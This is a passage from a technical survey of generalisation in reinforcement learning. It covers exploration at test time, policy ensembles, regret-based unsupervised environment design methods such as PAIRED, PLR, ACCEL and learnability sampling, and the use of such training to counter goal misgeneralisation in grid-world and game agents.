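ExpGen solved 83% of unseen mazes, compared with 56% for PPO. The gains are large in Maze and Heist, where every level needs its own route. In BigFish and Plunder, nearly all the improvement over PPO comes from IDAAC, which learns to ignore irrelevant features of the levels. Dodgeball scores stayed low with every method in the table, though EDE, which explores more during training, reached 13.3. Exploring during training seems to solve different problems from exploring during the test.

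Memory alone does not produce this kind of search. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see neither the walls nor the goal. It solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did about as well as an agent moving at random. They had expected this, because an agent with memory can work out which training maze it is in and then follow the route it learned there.

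The same group later applied the idea to learning from human players. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people demonstrated Maze and Heist while seeing either the whole level or only their immediate surroundings. Those who saw everything went straight to the goal, like the robot with its map, and the others had to search. Agents trained on the demonstrations always saw the whole level, and those that copied the searchers did better on unseen levels. The paper's theorem bounds the regret by several terms, one of which is proportional to √(I/m), where I is the amount of information the demonstrator has about the task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving the information reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks.

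### Averaging out the errors

An ensemble can also help without any exploration in the test, by making the robot better at reading maps. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, take an agent that has finished training and teach several new networks to imitate it in states from the training levels. They then average the outputs of these "students". Under strict assumptions, including infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal in training, the regret in testing is at most a constant times

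κ · C₁ + C₂/√N

where N is the number of students, κ measures how poorly the training levels cover the variation in the test, and C₁ and C₂ are further constants. A hundred students reduce the second term to a tenth of its value for one and leave the first unchanged.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to reach a target from four positions on a circle around it in training, and from any position on that circle in testing. The average return in testing was 0.78 with one student and 0.98 with a hundred, compared with 1.17 in training. With eight training positions instead of four, a single student's test return rose to 1.11, a larger gain than from adding 99 students. In Four Rooms, where most of the assumptions fail, ten students trained on varied data reached 0.84 on unseen levels, compared with 0.74 for their teacher.

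### Where the beliefs come from

LEEP and ExpGen use disagreement between policies as a sign of uncertainty, but policies trained on the same levels can make the same mistake. In the T-mazes whose training exits are all on the left, every sample of the training levels also has only left exits. Four policies that have each learned a fixed move per square will therefore all turn left in a new maze, and all stay at the dead end if the exit is not there. Their regret is 0.86, but they don't disagree, so nothing signals uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation that uses few samples from the posterior, and they expect better approximations to be hard to scale up.

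*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of learned models of the environment instead. In its simplest experiment, the training data covers only one arm of a two-armed bandit, and that arm pays out half of the time. The models make similar predictions about this arm and widely different ones about the other. In the test, an agent trained to do well on average across the models briefly tries the unseen arm and then commits to one of the two. It loses a little when the unseen arm is worse and gains a lot when that arm is better. In longer tasks, the models' errors build up from step to step, so the method stops a simulated run when the models' predictions differ too much.

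Trying the unseen arm risks little here, but in other environments a single wrong action could be disastrous. Zisselman and colleagues suggest a second ensemble that estimates how good each action is, so the agent can avoid exploratory actions that all the ensemble's members rate poorly. This would help only with dangers the ensemble has learned to recognise.

Even an exact posterior depends on the prior. If an agent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to shirt, coat and dress, but the true frequencies are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it will guess the labels in the wrong order and make 1.5 wrong guesses on average. An agent with the right beliefs would make only 0.5, so the wrong prior adds 1.0. An engineer who trusted the agent's beliefs would expect a regret of 0.5 and consider the policy optimal.

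Kleine Buening and colleagues study the alternative of planning for the prior that makes the agent's unavoidable regret as large as possible. With three labels, this prior gives each a probability of one third, and an agent that tries them in random order makes one wrong guess on average, whichever label is correct. That is twice as many as elimination makes with correct beliefs, and two thirds as many as it makes with reversed ones. In general, the worst prior is not an even one. In their experiments, policies designed for the worst prior held up better than policies that assumed an even one.

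## PAIRED and its successors: choosing training levels by estimated regret

Planning for the worst prior requires a list of possible environments. A maze game has too many levels to list, but a program can search for levels where the agent's regret is high and train the agent on those. This is the main idea behind much of unsupervised environment design. The designer provides an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, and an automatic process called the teacher sets them, repeatedly choosing or building levels to suit the agent's current ability.

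*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) describes its method as a form of active learning, and the description fits the whole family of methods. The teacher picks the level from which the agent should learn most, much as a classical active learner requests the most informative label. Domain randomisation is the special case where the teacher rates all levels equally.

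### Why making the agent fail is not enough

An adversary that chooses levels to maximise the agent's regret has no incentive to make them impossible, because regret is 0 in a level that no policy can solve. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's reward does have that incentive. In a maze, it learns to wall off the goal, so every policy fails and the agent has nothing to learn.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two levels and two policies. Policy A earns 0 in both levels, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. A is better when policies are judged by their lowest return, but B is better under minimax regret because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A.

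In another example from Dennis and colleagues, policy C earns 75 in each of five levels. Five other policies each fail a different level, earning 0 there and 100 in the other four. If the levels are equally likely, these five average 80, so they are the better choice for someone who cares only about average return. But C never fails, and its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret always picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and the returns for success and failure are far enough apart.

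They also tested both kinds of adversary on a simulated hopping robot, whose joints the adversary could push. At full strength, the adversary that minimised return drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The adversary that maximised regret kept the task possible.

### PAIRED's three players

Calculating exact regret would require the best policy for every new maze. Dennis and colleagues use a second agent as the reference policy instead, in a method they call PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). Each round of training has four steps:

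1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments, it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent the researchers want to train, plays the level several times. So does the antagonist, a second agent of the same design.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
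4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An impossible maze gives both agents a return of 0, so the adversary gets no reward for it. Among the mazes that only the antagonist can solve, the adversary gets the most reward for the easiest. An agent that reaches the goal after M of T allowed steps receives a return of 1 − 0.9 · M/T. If 250 steps are allowed and the protagonist fails, the estimated regret is 0.91 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps and 0.64 for one that it solves in 100. This encourages the adversary to build mazes just beyond the protagonist's ability, and to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

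The theoretical guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own policy. If the adversary and the antagonist also cannot do better by changing their policies together, the protagonist's policy makes its largest regret over all levels as small as possible. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as a single player, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum, so the classical minimax theorem applies.

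The condition about changing together matters because, without it, training can settle into a state where the protagonist never learns to solve spiral mazes, for example. Suppose neither agent can solve them. The adversary gains nothing by building one, because both agents would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve them, because the adversary never builds any. For such a state, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

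Agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with the alternatives. In a hand-designed labyrinth, they reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-minimising adversary and 0% for those trained with domain randomisation. In another difficult maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials, while the others never succeeded.

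The antagonist can also cause problems. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED's adversary exploited whatever the antagonist did better than the protagonist. The tracks became gradually simpler, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones.

### Prioritised level replay

An adversary that builds mazes is hard to train because it places dozens of walls before receiving a score. Prioritised level replay (PLR) takes levels from a random generator instead of a trained adversary and chooses which ones the agent should play again.

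PLR relies on the agent's value function V(s), its estimate of the return still to come from its current situation s. Many standard algorithms train one alongside the policy. A large error in this estimate suggests that the agent still has something to learn. The procedure is as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, choose at random between a new level and a replay.
2. After the episode, score the level by the average size of the errors in V.
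3. When choosing a replay, rank the levels by score and give the level in place k a weight of (1/k)^(1/β).
4. Make a small share ρ of the choices by how long ago the agent last played each level, because old scores describe an agent that has since changed.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel used β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 in Procgen. This β gives the highest-scoring level 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the next one, so nearly all replays chosen by score go to a single level until the scores change. Without the share of replays chosen by age, the gains over uniform sampling disappeared.

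With 200 training levels per game, PLR raised the average return on unseen levels by 28% relative to uniform sampling, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. In BigFish, the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, but in Maze it stayed at 5.5. Combining PLR with data augmentation improved the average return by 76%. In Dodgeball, PLR alone scored 1.8, augmentation alone 5.1, and the two together 10.3, so the benefits of better levels and better image processing can depend on each other.

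### Robust PLR: training on less data

The original score does not estimate regret, since it rises when the agent does worse than expected as well as when it does better. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replaced it with regret estimates. Their robust version also trains the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels so that the program can score them, which looks wasteful because it is not trained on that play.

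The reason is that random levels pull the agent towards good average performance, at the expense of its worst case. Suppose that a share q of training comes from the levels with the highest regret and the rest from random levels. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by up to

2 · (highest possible return − lowest possible return) · (1 − q)

With returns between 0 and 1, this is 1 for q = 0.5, which guarantees nothing, 0.1 for q = 0.95, and zero only for q = 1.

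In the car-racing game, robust PLR did significantly better than the original PLR on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, although it learned from only half the episodes it played. In mazes, well before 250 million steps, both versions of PLR did significantly better than PAIRED did after 3 billion. As with PAIRED, the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Robust PLR also depends on its random generator producing useful levels often enough.

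### ACCEL: editing levels instead of sampling them

Useful levels become rarer as the agent improves. A random arrangement of walls seldom forms a long winding corridor, and PLR cannot extend a corridor that it has already found. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore added a step to robust PLR. Their algorithm, ACCEL, repeats this cycle:

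1. Pick a level with high estimated regret from the stored set, and train the agent on it.
2. Make a few random edits, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
3. Let the agent play the edited level without learning from it, and estimate its regret there.
4. Store the edited level if the estimate is high enough.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms, and the stored levels became complex through many small edits. The method relies on small edits usually changing regret only a little. In a maze, however, one extra wall can block the only route and reduce the regret to zero. The third step is meant to filter out such levels, so the quality of the regret estimate matters a great deal.

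Parker-Holder and colleagues reported that ACCEL solved nearly all of their held-out mazes, while robust PLR solved less than 80%. Later experiments found a smaller and less consistent advantage for ACCEL. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) ran both methods with fewer parallel copies of the agent. ACCEL led by 54% to 45% halfway through training, but robust PLR finished ahead by 65% to 60%. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) varies the agent's task as well as the level, and only 2.7% of random combinations are solvable. The paper reports similar final results for robust PLR and ACCEL, both far ahead of domain randomisation, though ACCEL learned faster early on.

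### Two stand-ins for regret

Robust PLR and ACCEL must estimate regret for every level, although the best possible return is unknown. They normally use one of two approximations, both based on the value function.

Positive value loss measures how much better things turned out than the agent predicted. At each step t, the one-step error in the prediction is

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward and γ the discount factor. The errors from that step onwards are then added up, with later ones counting for less:

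A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Positive value loss is the average of A_t over the episode, with negative values replaced by 0.

Maximum Monte Carlo compares the agent's predictions with the highest return R_max that it has ever achieved in the level:

maximum Monte Carlo = average, over steps, of R_max − V(s_t)

The benchmark no longer depends on the agent's latest attempt, but it still depends on the agent having done well at least once.

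Both can go wrong when, for example, two mazes look alike until just before the end. Suppose the agent always solves the first and never solves the second, although it could. Success earns 1, with no discounting. The agent cannot tell the mazes apart, so it predicts a return of 0.5 in each.

| | Exact regret | Positive value loss (λ = 1) | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze it always solves | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
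| Maze it never solves | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both estimates of regret rank the two mazes in the wrong order. In the first maze, the agent keeps doing better than it predicted, which counts as room for improvement. In the second, the estimated regret is lower because the agent has never had a success to compare with its failures.

Better predictions would help, but positive value loss would still differ from regret. Suppose the agent succeeds in a level with probability p and correctly predicts p at every step. A_t is then 1 − p after a success and negative after a failure, and negative values count as 0. The expected positive value loss is therefore p(1 − p), while the regret in a solvable level is 1 − p.

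Maximum Monte Carlo has another bias if R_max is undiscounted, as Cho and colleagues describe it, while the value function discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that plays perfectly and predicts its return perfectly has zero regret, but it still gets a score of 0.08 in a maze with a 15-step route and 0.37 in one with a 100-step route.

### No Regrets: the stand-ins tested

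*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these errors matter in practice. It introduced JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot finds its way to a goal using laser distance readings. The leading regret-based methods did no better than domain randomisation when the simulation had several robots at once.

To find out why, the team collected 2,500 single-robot levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and calculated the regret estimates for each. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, whereas regret should fall. Positive value loss was slightly higher for levels that the robot solved only sometimes, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored just as high. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees so little of its surroundings cannot predict its return well. The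 two lookalike mazes show how this could happen.

The levels stored for replay were mostly ones the agent had already mastered, so much of its practice was wasted. Averaged over training, the agent's median success rate on these levels was between 95% and 100%, depending on the method and the regret estimate used.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by their learnability instead:

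learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate in the level. The first factor is the chance that an attempt provides a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The table compares this score with exact regret and with the naive score 1 − p, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Level | p | Exact regret | 1 − p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
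| Solvable, but never solved so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rarely solved | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Solved half of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), runs the current agent on thousands of random levels at regular intervals without training it on them. It then calculates p(1 − p) for each level, keeps the highest-scoring levels, and trains the agent on those, sometimes mixed with random ones. The extra attempts add little time in a fast simulator. In the grid mazes of Minigrid, a standard test bed for these methods, they took about 2 seconds of a 38-second round. They could take far longer in a slow simulator or with a physical robot.

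### Testing the worst levels

Researchers usually test such agents on a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues instead measured the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here means the agent's average success rate in the levels where it does worst. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran the agent ten times in each, and selected the worst α per cent (100 levels when α = 1). They then ran the agent again in those levels and reported only the new results, because some levels would have been selected only through bad luck. Since every level is solvable, a low success rate means high regret.

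In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 levels, but SFL was clearly better on the worst ones. The same happened in Minigrid, where most methods were about equal on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL's advantage disappeared in levels with half as many walls. SFL also came first in JaxNav with several robots and in XLand-Minigrid, a family of grid worlds whose rules and goals vary.

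The team also trained an agent with exact regret as the score, using 1 − p and sampling only solvable levels, though a teacher normally doesn't know which levels are solvable. In single-robot JaxNav, this agent matched SFL on both the worst-case test and the hand-designed levels, and no other method did. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did badly because it favoured impossible ones. This is good evidence that the older methods failed because of their estimates, and that regret itself was a sound target. Using learnability as the score also improved the older replay methods.

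Which levels score zero matters more than the exact shape of the learnability score. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 still beat the older methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by less than SFL did. A score resembling exact regret, which rises as the success rate falls but drops to 0 for levels never solved, matched SFL in JaxNav but did worse in XLand-Minigrid.

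### When regret cannot fall any further

Exact regret also has a weakness. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of levels that contains ordinary mazes and two T-mazes. The T-mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, and it cannot turn back. Under minimax regret, the best it can do is choose each arm with equal probability, which leaves a regret of 1 in both T-mazes. Reaching the goal in an ordinary maze earns 0.9, so regret there is at most 0.9.

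A teacher that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The agent still satisfies minimax regret, because its largest regret is as small as possible. If the agent can turn back, tossing a coin leaves a regret of only 0.08, so the teacher would choose almost any unsolved maze over such a T-maze.

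Their remedy is to apply minimax regret in stages:

1. Train the agent until its largest regret cannot fall any further, and note which levels the teacher is choosing.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels.
3. Remove those levels, and minimise the largest regret over the rest by changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until no levels are left.

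The agent's regret in the removed levels stays the same, and each stage lowers the largest regret in the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. The practical version, ReMiDi, runs a few stages and rejects new levels that the agent could not distinguish from earlier ones.

Beukman and colleagues tested ReMiDi in a game with 64 levers, where pulling the one correct lever earns 1 and pulling any other loses 1. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In the others, the hidden levels, it has to guess, and all rewards are ten times as large. Random guessing in a hidden level has an expected return of −9.7, so the regret is 19.7, while the regret in a visible level is at most 2. Robust PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on the hidden levels and failed at the visible ones. ReMiDi did equally well on the hidden levels and solved the visible ones perfectly.

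The team designed these experiments to produce stagnation and acknowledges that it has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate estimates of regret don't reliably pick out the levels where regret is highest. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires working out which situations can arise in which levels, which is easy in a small grid and hard in a complex simulation.

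### New estimates in 2025 and 2026

TRACED keeps positive value loss and adds a second term. A separate network learns to predict what the agent will observe next, and the level's score becomes

positive value loss + α · (average prediction error)

The idea is that an agent may also fall short because it does not know how its actions will affect the level. Cho and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the right α tightens a bound on the error of the regret estimate. But prediction error is not a form of regret, since even a perfect player could not predict a level full of random events. Performance depended heavily on α. The average success rate in 12 held-out mazes was 60% without the new term, 70% with α = 1 and 7% with α = 100.

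TRACED also gives priority to levels that seem to help the agent on other levels. After the agent trains on a level, TRACED measures how much the estimated regret has fallen on the levels replayed next, and adds a multiple of the average fall to the earlier level's score. For example, if the estimates for three levels go from 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the average fall is 0.1. The credit is approximate because the agent usually trains on several levels at a time.

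The main comparison used ten training runs per method. This table gives success rates in four of the 12 mazes and the average over all 12. TRACED had half as much training as the other methods.

| Held-out maze | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | ACCEL | TRACED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16Rooms | 51% | 86% | 65% | 53% |
| SmallCorridor | 74% | 61% | 22% | 49% |
| Labyrinth2 | 18% | 64% | 78% | 96% |
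| PerfectMaze | 20% | 55% | 53% | 64% |
| Average of all 12 | 41% | 65% | 60% | 66% |

The ranking changes from maze to maze. Domain randomisation has the lowest average, but it beats ACCEL by 52 points in SmallCorridor. A different selection of mazes could easily have produced a different winner, which supports Rutherford and colleagues' case for testing on large random samples. TRACED's average is hardly higher than robust PLR's, so its clearest advantage is speed. With equal training, TRACED averaged 66% and robust PLR averaged 45%.

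Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, return to using a trained level generator. Their method, DEGen, rewards the generator more often, so it can more easily learn which of its choices made a level difficult. They combine DEGen with a new estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. They report that the new estimate identifies challenging levels that older ones miss, and that the combination consistently outperforms existing methods, especially in larger environments.

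Other researchers have switched to learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) trains agents in worlds that a program writes as code. It selects levels using p(1 − p) and cites the results of *No Regrets* as the reason.

### Regret or learnability?

On this evidence, learnability is a better guide than estimated regret for choosing training levels, at least in games with a clear success or failure and a fast simulator. A program can measure learnability by counting successes, but it has to estimate regret. But the advantage over the best regret estimates may be small. In JaxNav with several robots, TRACED did about as well as SFL without measuring success rates, although that comparison had only three training runs per method and about a fifth as much training as the original experiment.

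Choosing levels by learnability does not prevent stagnation. An agent that picks a side at random in Beukman and colleagues' T-mazes succeeds half the time, so both mazes keep the maximum learnability of 0.25 however long it trains. For outcomes that are not simply success or failure, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts, of which p(1 − p) is a special case. But where rewards depend partly on luck, this would favour levels that are merely random.

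Learnability also fails on levels that the agent never solves. If an agent has learned to turn left in every T-maze, a maze with its exit on the right has a learnability of 0, the same as an impossible maze, although the agent's regret there is 0.86. Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo can miss this maze too, because the agent has never earned a reward there. Revealing the problem would take exact regret, a capable antagonist or an occasional lucky success.

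Scoring levels does not help if the generator never produces the right kind. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues warn that their methods cannot prepare an agent for environments that the free parameters leave out. If the right levels are rare but do appear, a teacher that detects the agent's regret on them can repeat them. For this reason, researchers have also tried these methods on agents that learn the wrong goal.

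## Cheese in the corner: regret and agents that learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues a proxy goal, one that merely coincided with the intended goal in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its proxy goal was to reach the right-hand end.

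Agents can also fail in new levels because their skills break down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one agent that showed both this failure and the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and in training it could watch a bot that followed the correct order. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When the bot visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have done better, scoring 0 or 1.

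*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) warns that the usual ways of improving generalisation can backfire. If an agent plans with a wrong idea of the reward, a more accurate model of its environment can make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether choosing training levels by regret prevents goal misgeneralisation. In their main example, a mouse in a maze of 13 by 13 squares earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" usually require the same route. They sort levels by whether training there would penalise a mouse that pursues the proxy goal:

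- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. So is a maze with the cheese walled in, because every policy earns 0 there. If the cheese is reachable somewhere else, the maze is normally distinguishing, since a mouse can run to the corner and stay there. The words "at least one" matter because the proxy goal rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner and then fetches the cheese is also optimal for the proxy goal.

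The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why a high average return is not enough

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and prove (Theorem 1) that if α ≤ ε, some policy meets this standard in training but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal and falls short of the best true return by more than βC.

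Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner and stays there loses nothing in the other 99%, and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Ignoring the cheese therefore costs it at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return could produce this mouse. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and the cheese is worth 1 in each, the same mouse loses everything. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because a mouse that goes for the cheese also meets the training standard.

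### Why minimax regret is enough, in theory

The mouse that runs to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.01 in training, but its largest regret is close to 1. Under Theorem 2, any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible value is also within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels, whatever α and β are. The proof takes three steps:

1. The policy can see the whole level, so it can act differently in each one. A single policy can therefore combine the best behaviour for every level and have zero regret everywhere.
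2. The smallest possible value of the largest regret is therefore 0, so a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in each level.
3. An average of numbers that are all at most ε is itself at most ε, however one weights them.

Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return on every distribution meets the minimax standard, because one of those distributions consists entirely of the policy's worst level. If the adversary that picks the levels misses the largest regret by up to δ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ.

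The first step fails when the agent cannot see which level it is in. The guarantee then weakens by the difference between the smallest achievable worst-case regret and the unavoidable regret in deployment. In the T-mazes with a hidden exit, the smallest worst-case regret is 0.08. If the exits are visible in deployment, the agent can avoid all regret there, so the guarantee weakens by 0.08. In the version by Beukman and colleagues, where the agent cannot turn back, the difference is 1, which leaves no guarantee for the ordinary mazes.

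### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL. They ran each regret-based method with two measures of regret, one estimated from the agent's own past returns and one calculated using the exact best return from a search program. Every test level came from the distinguishing generator.

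| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | about 10% |

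Below these shares, the agents trained with domain randomisation did well in non-distinguishing levels and badly in distinguishing ones. To check that the agents had not become incompetent, the team scored the same behaviour by the proxy goal. Those scores were high where the true return was low, so the agents could still navigate but were pursuing the proxy goal.

In the corner world, all the regret-based methods still worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. A run in the corner world draws about 1.6 million random levels, so about 16 would have been distinguishing at the lowest share. ACCEL edited the few it found to make more, which explains why a level's frequency in the original distribution matters much less than under domain randomisation.

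Longer training with domain randomisation is a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish world, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps, as one would expect if more training reduces ε. With even fewer distinguishing levels, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

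Training with an adversary that minimises return, rather than maximising regret, produced agents that did badly even with the cheese in the corner. In the corner world, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with 18% of levels from the non-distinguishing generator.

The team also tested agents in one maze with the cheese placed on each of 122 squares in turn. Some agents that usually found the cheese had blind spots, squares where they failed to collect it. An agent can therefore do well on average over distinguishing levels and still have a large worst-case regret.

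### The adversary that chose the wrong levels

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate regret. It did so much as maximum Monte Carlo does, by subtracting the agent's recent average return in a level from the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. This estimate tends to be too low in a level with ten keys and three chests, because with so few chests the agent seldom opens several by chance.

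Suppose the agent spends so long collecting keys that it always opens one of the three chests. Ignoring discounting, its regret is 2, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0. In a level with three keys and ten chests, it opens two chests half the time and three otherwise, so the estimate is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The adversary then picks the second level, where the agent has less to learn. ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels it picks, which may be why the bias hurt it more than it hurt robust PLR.

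With exact regret, ACCEL performed well in the same world. But for each level, the search program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests, which would be infeasible in a game of realistic size. Estimating regret with the agent's value function carries a different risk. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent's value function had learned a proxy goal different from the one guiding the agent's actions.

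### Which goal the agent picks up

An agent is more likely to learn a wrong goal if that goal is easier to see than the right one. In the dish world, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish only once, even domain randomisation became fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. The 1% threshold in the table therefore depends on how the maze is presented as well as on the training method. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

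In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied these preferences by training 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. Although the agents had never had to choose between objects in training, a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

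Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. Features of the first-stage goal also kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new features. An agent may therefore pursue the wrong goal because that goal was correct in an earlier stage of training.

Agents sometimes follow colour rather than shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.

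### What the trainer has to get right

Theorem 2 applies to every distribution over a given set of levels, but only if the trainer can use the whole set. Robust PLR cannot replay distinguishing levels if none ever appear. The version of ACCEL in the main experiments could not create them, because its edits never moved the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that did, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. Someone still had to make the cheese's position adjustable, which requires at least suspecting that it might matter.

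The situation missing from training may also be one that the agent creates. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters and with shields that protected against them. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, the agent destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields instead of apples. Training with 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then experienced a world without monsters. If a trainer cannot produce such situations in advance, the agent may have to ask an expert when it meets one.

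The reward also has to be right in the rare levels. Suppose the reward program checks only whether the mouse has reached the top-left corner, which is correct in 99% of mazes. A mouse that runs to the corner then has zero regret everywhere under this reward, and the adversary finds nothing to correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this fault goal misspecification, distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, and notes that both can occur together. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in unusual levels. This is a problem for their method because it deliberately concentrates training on those levels.

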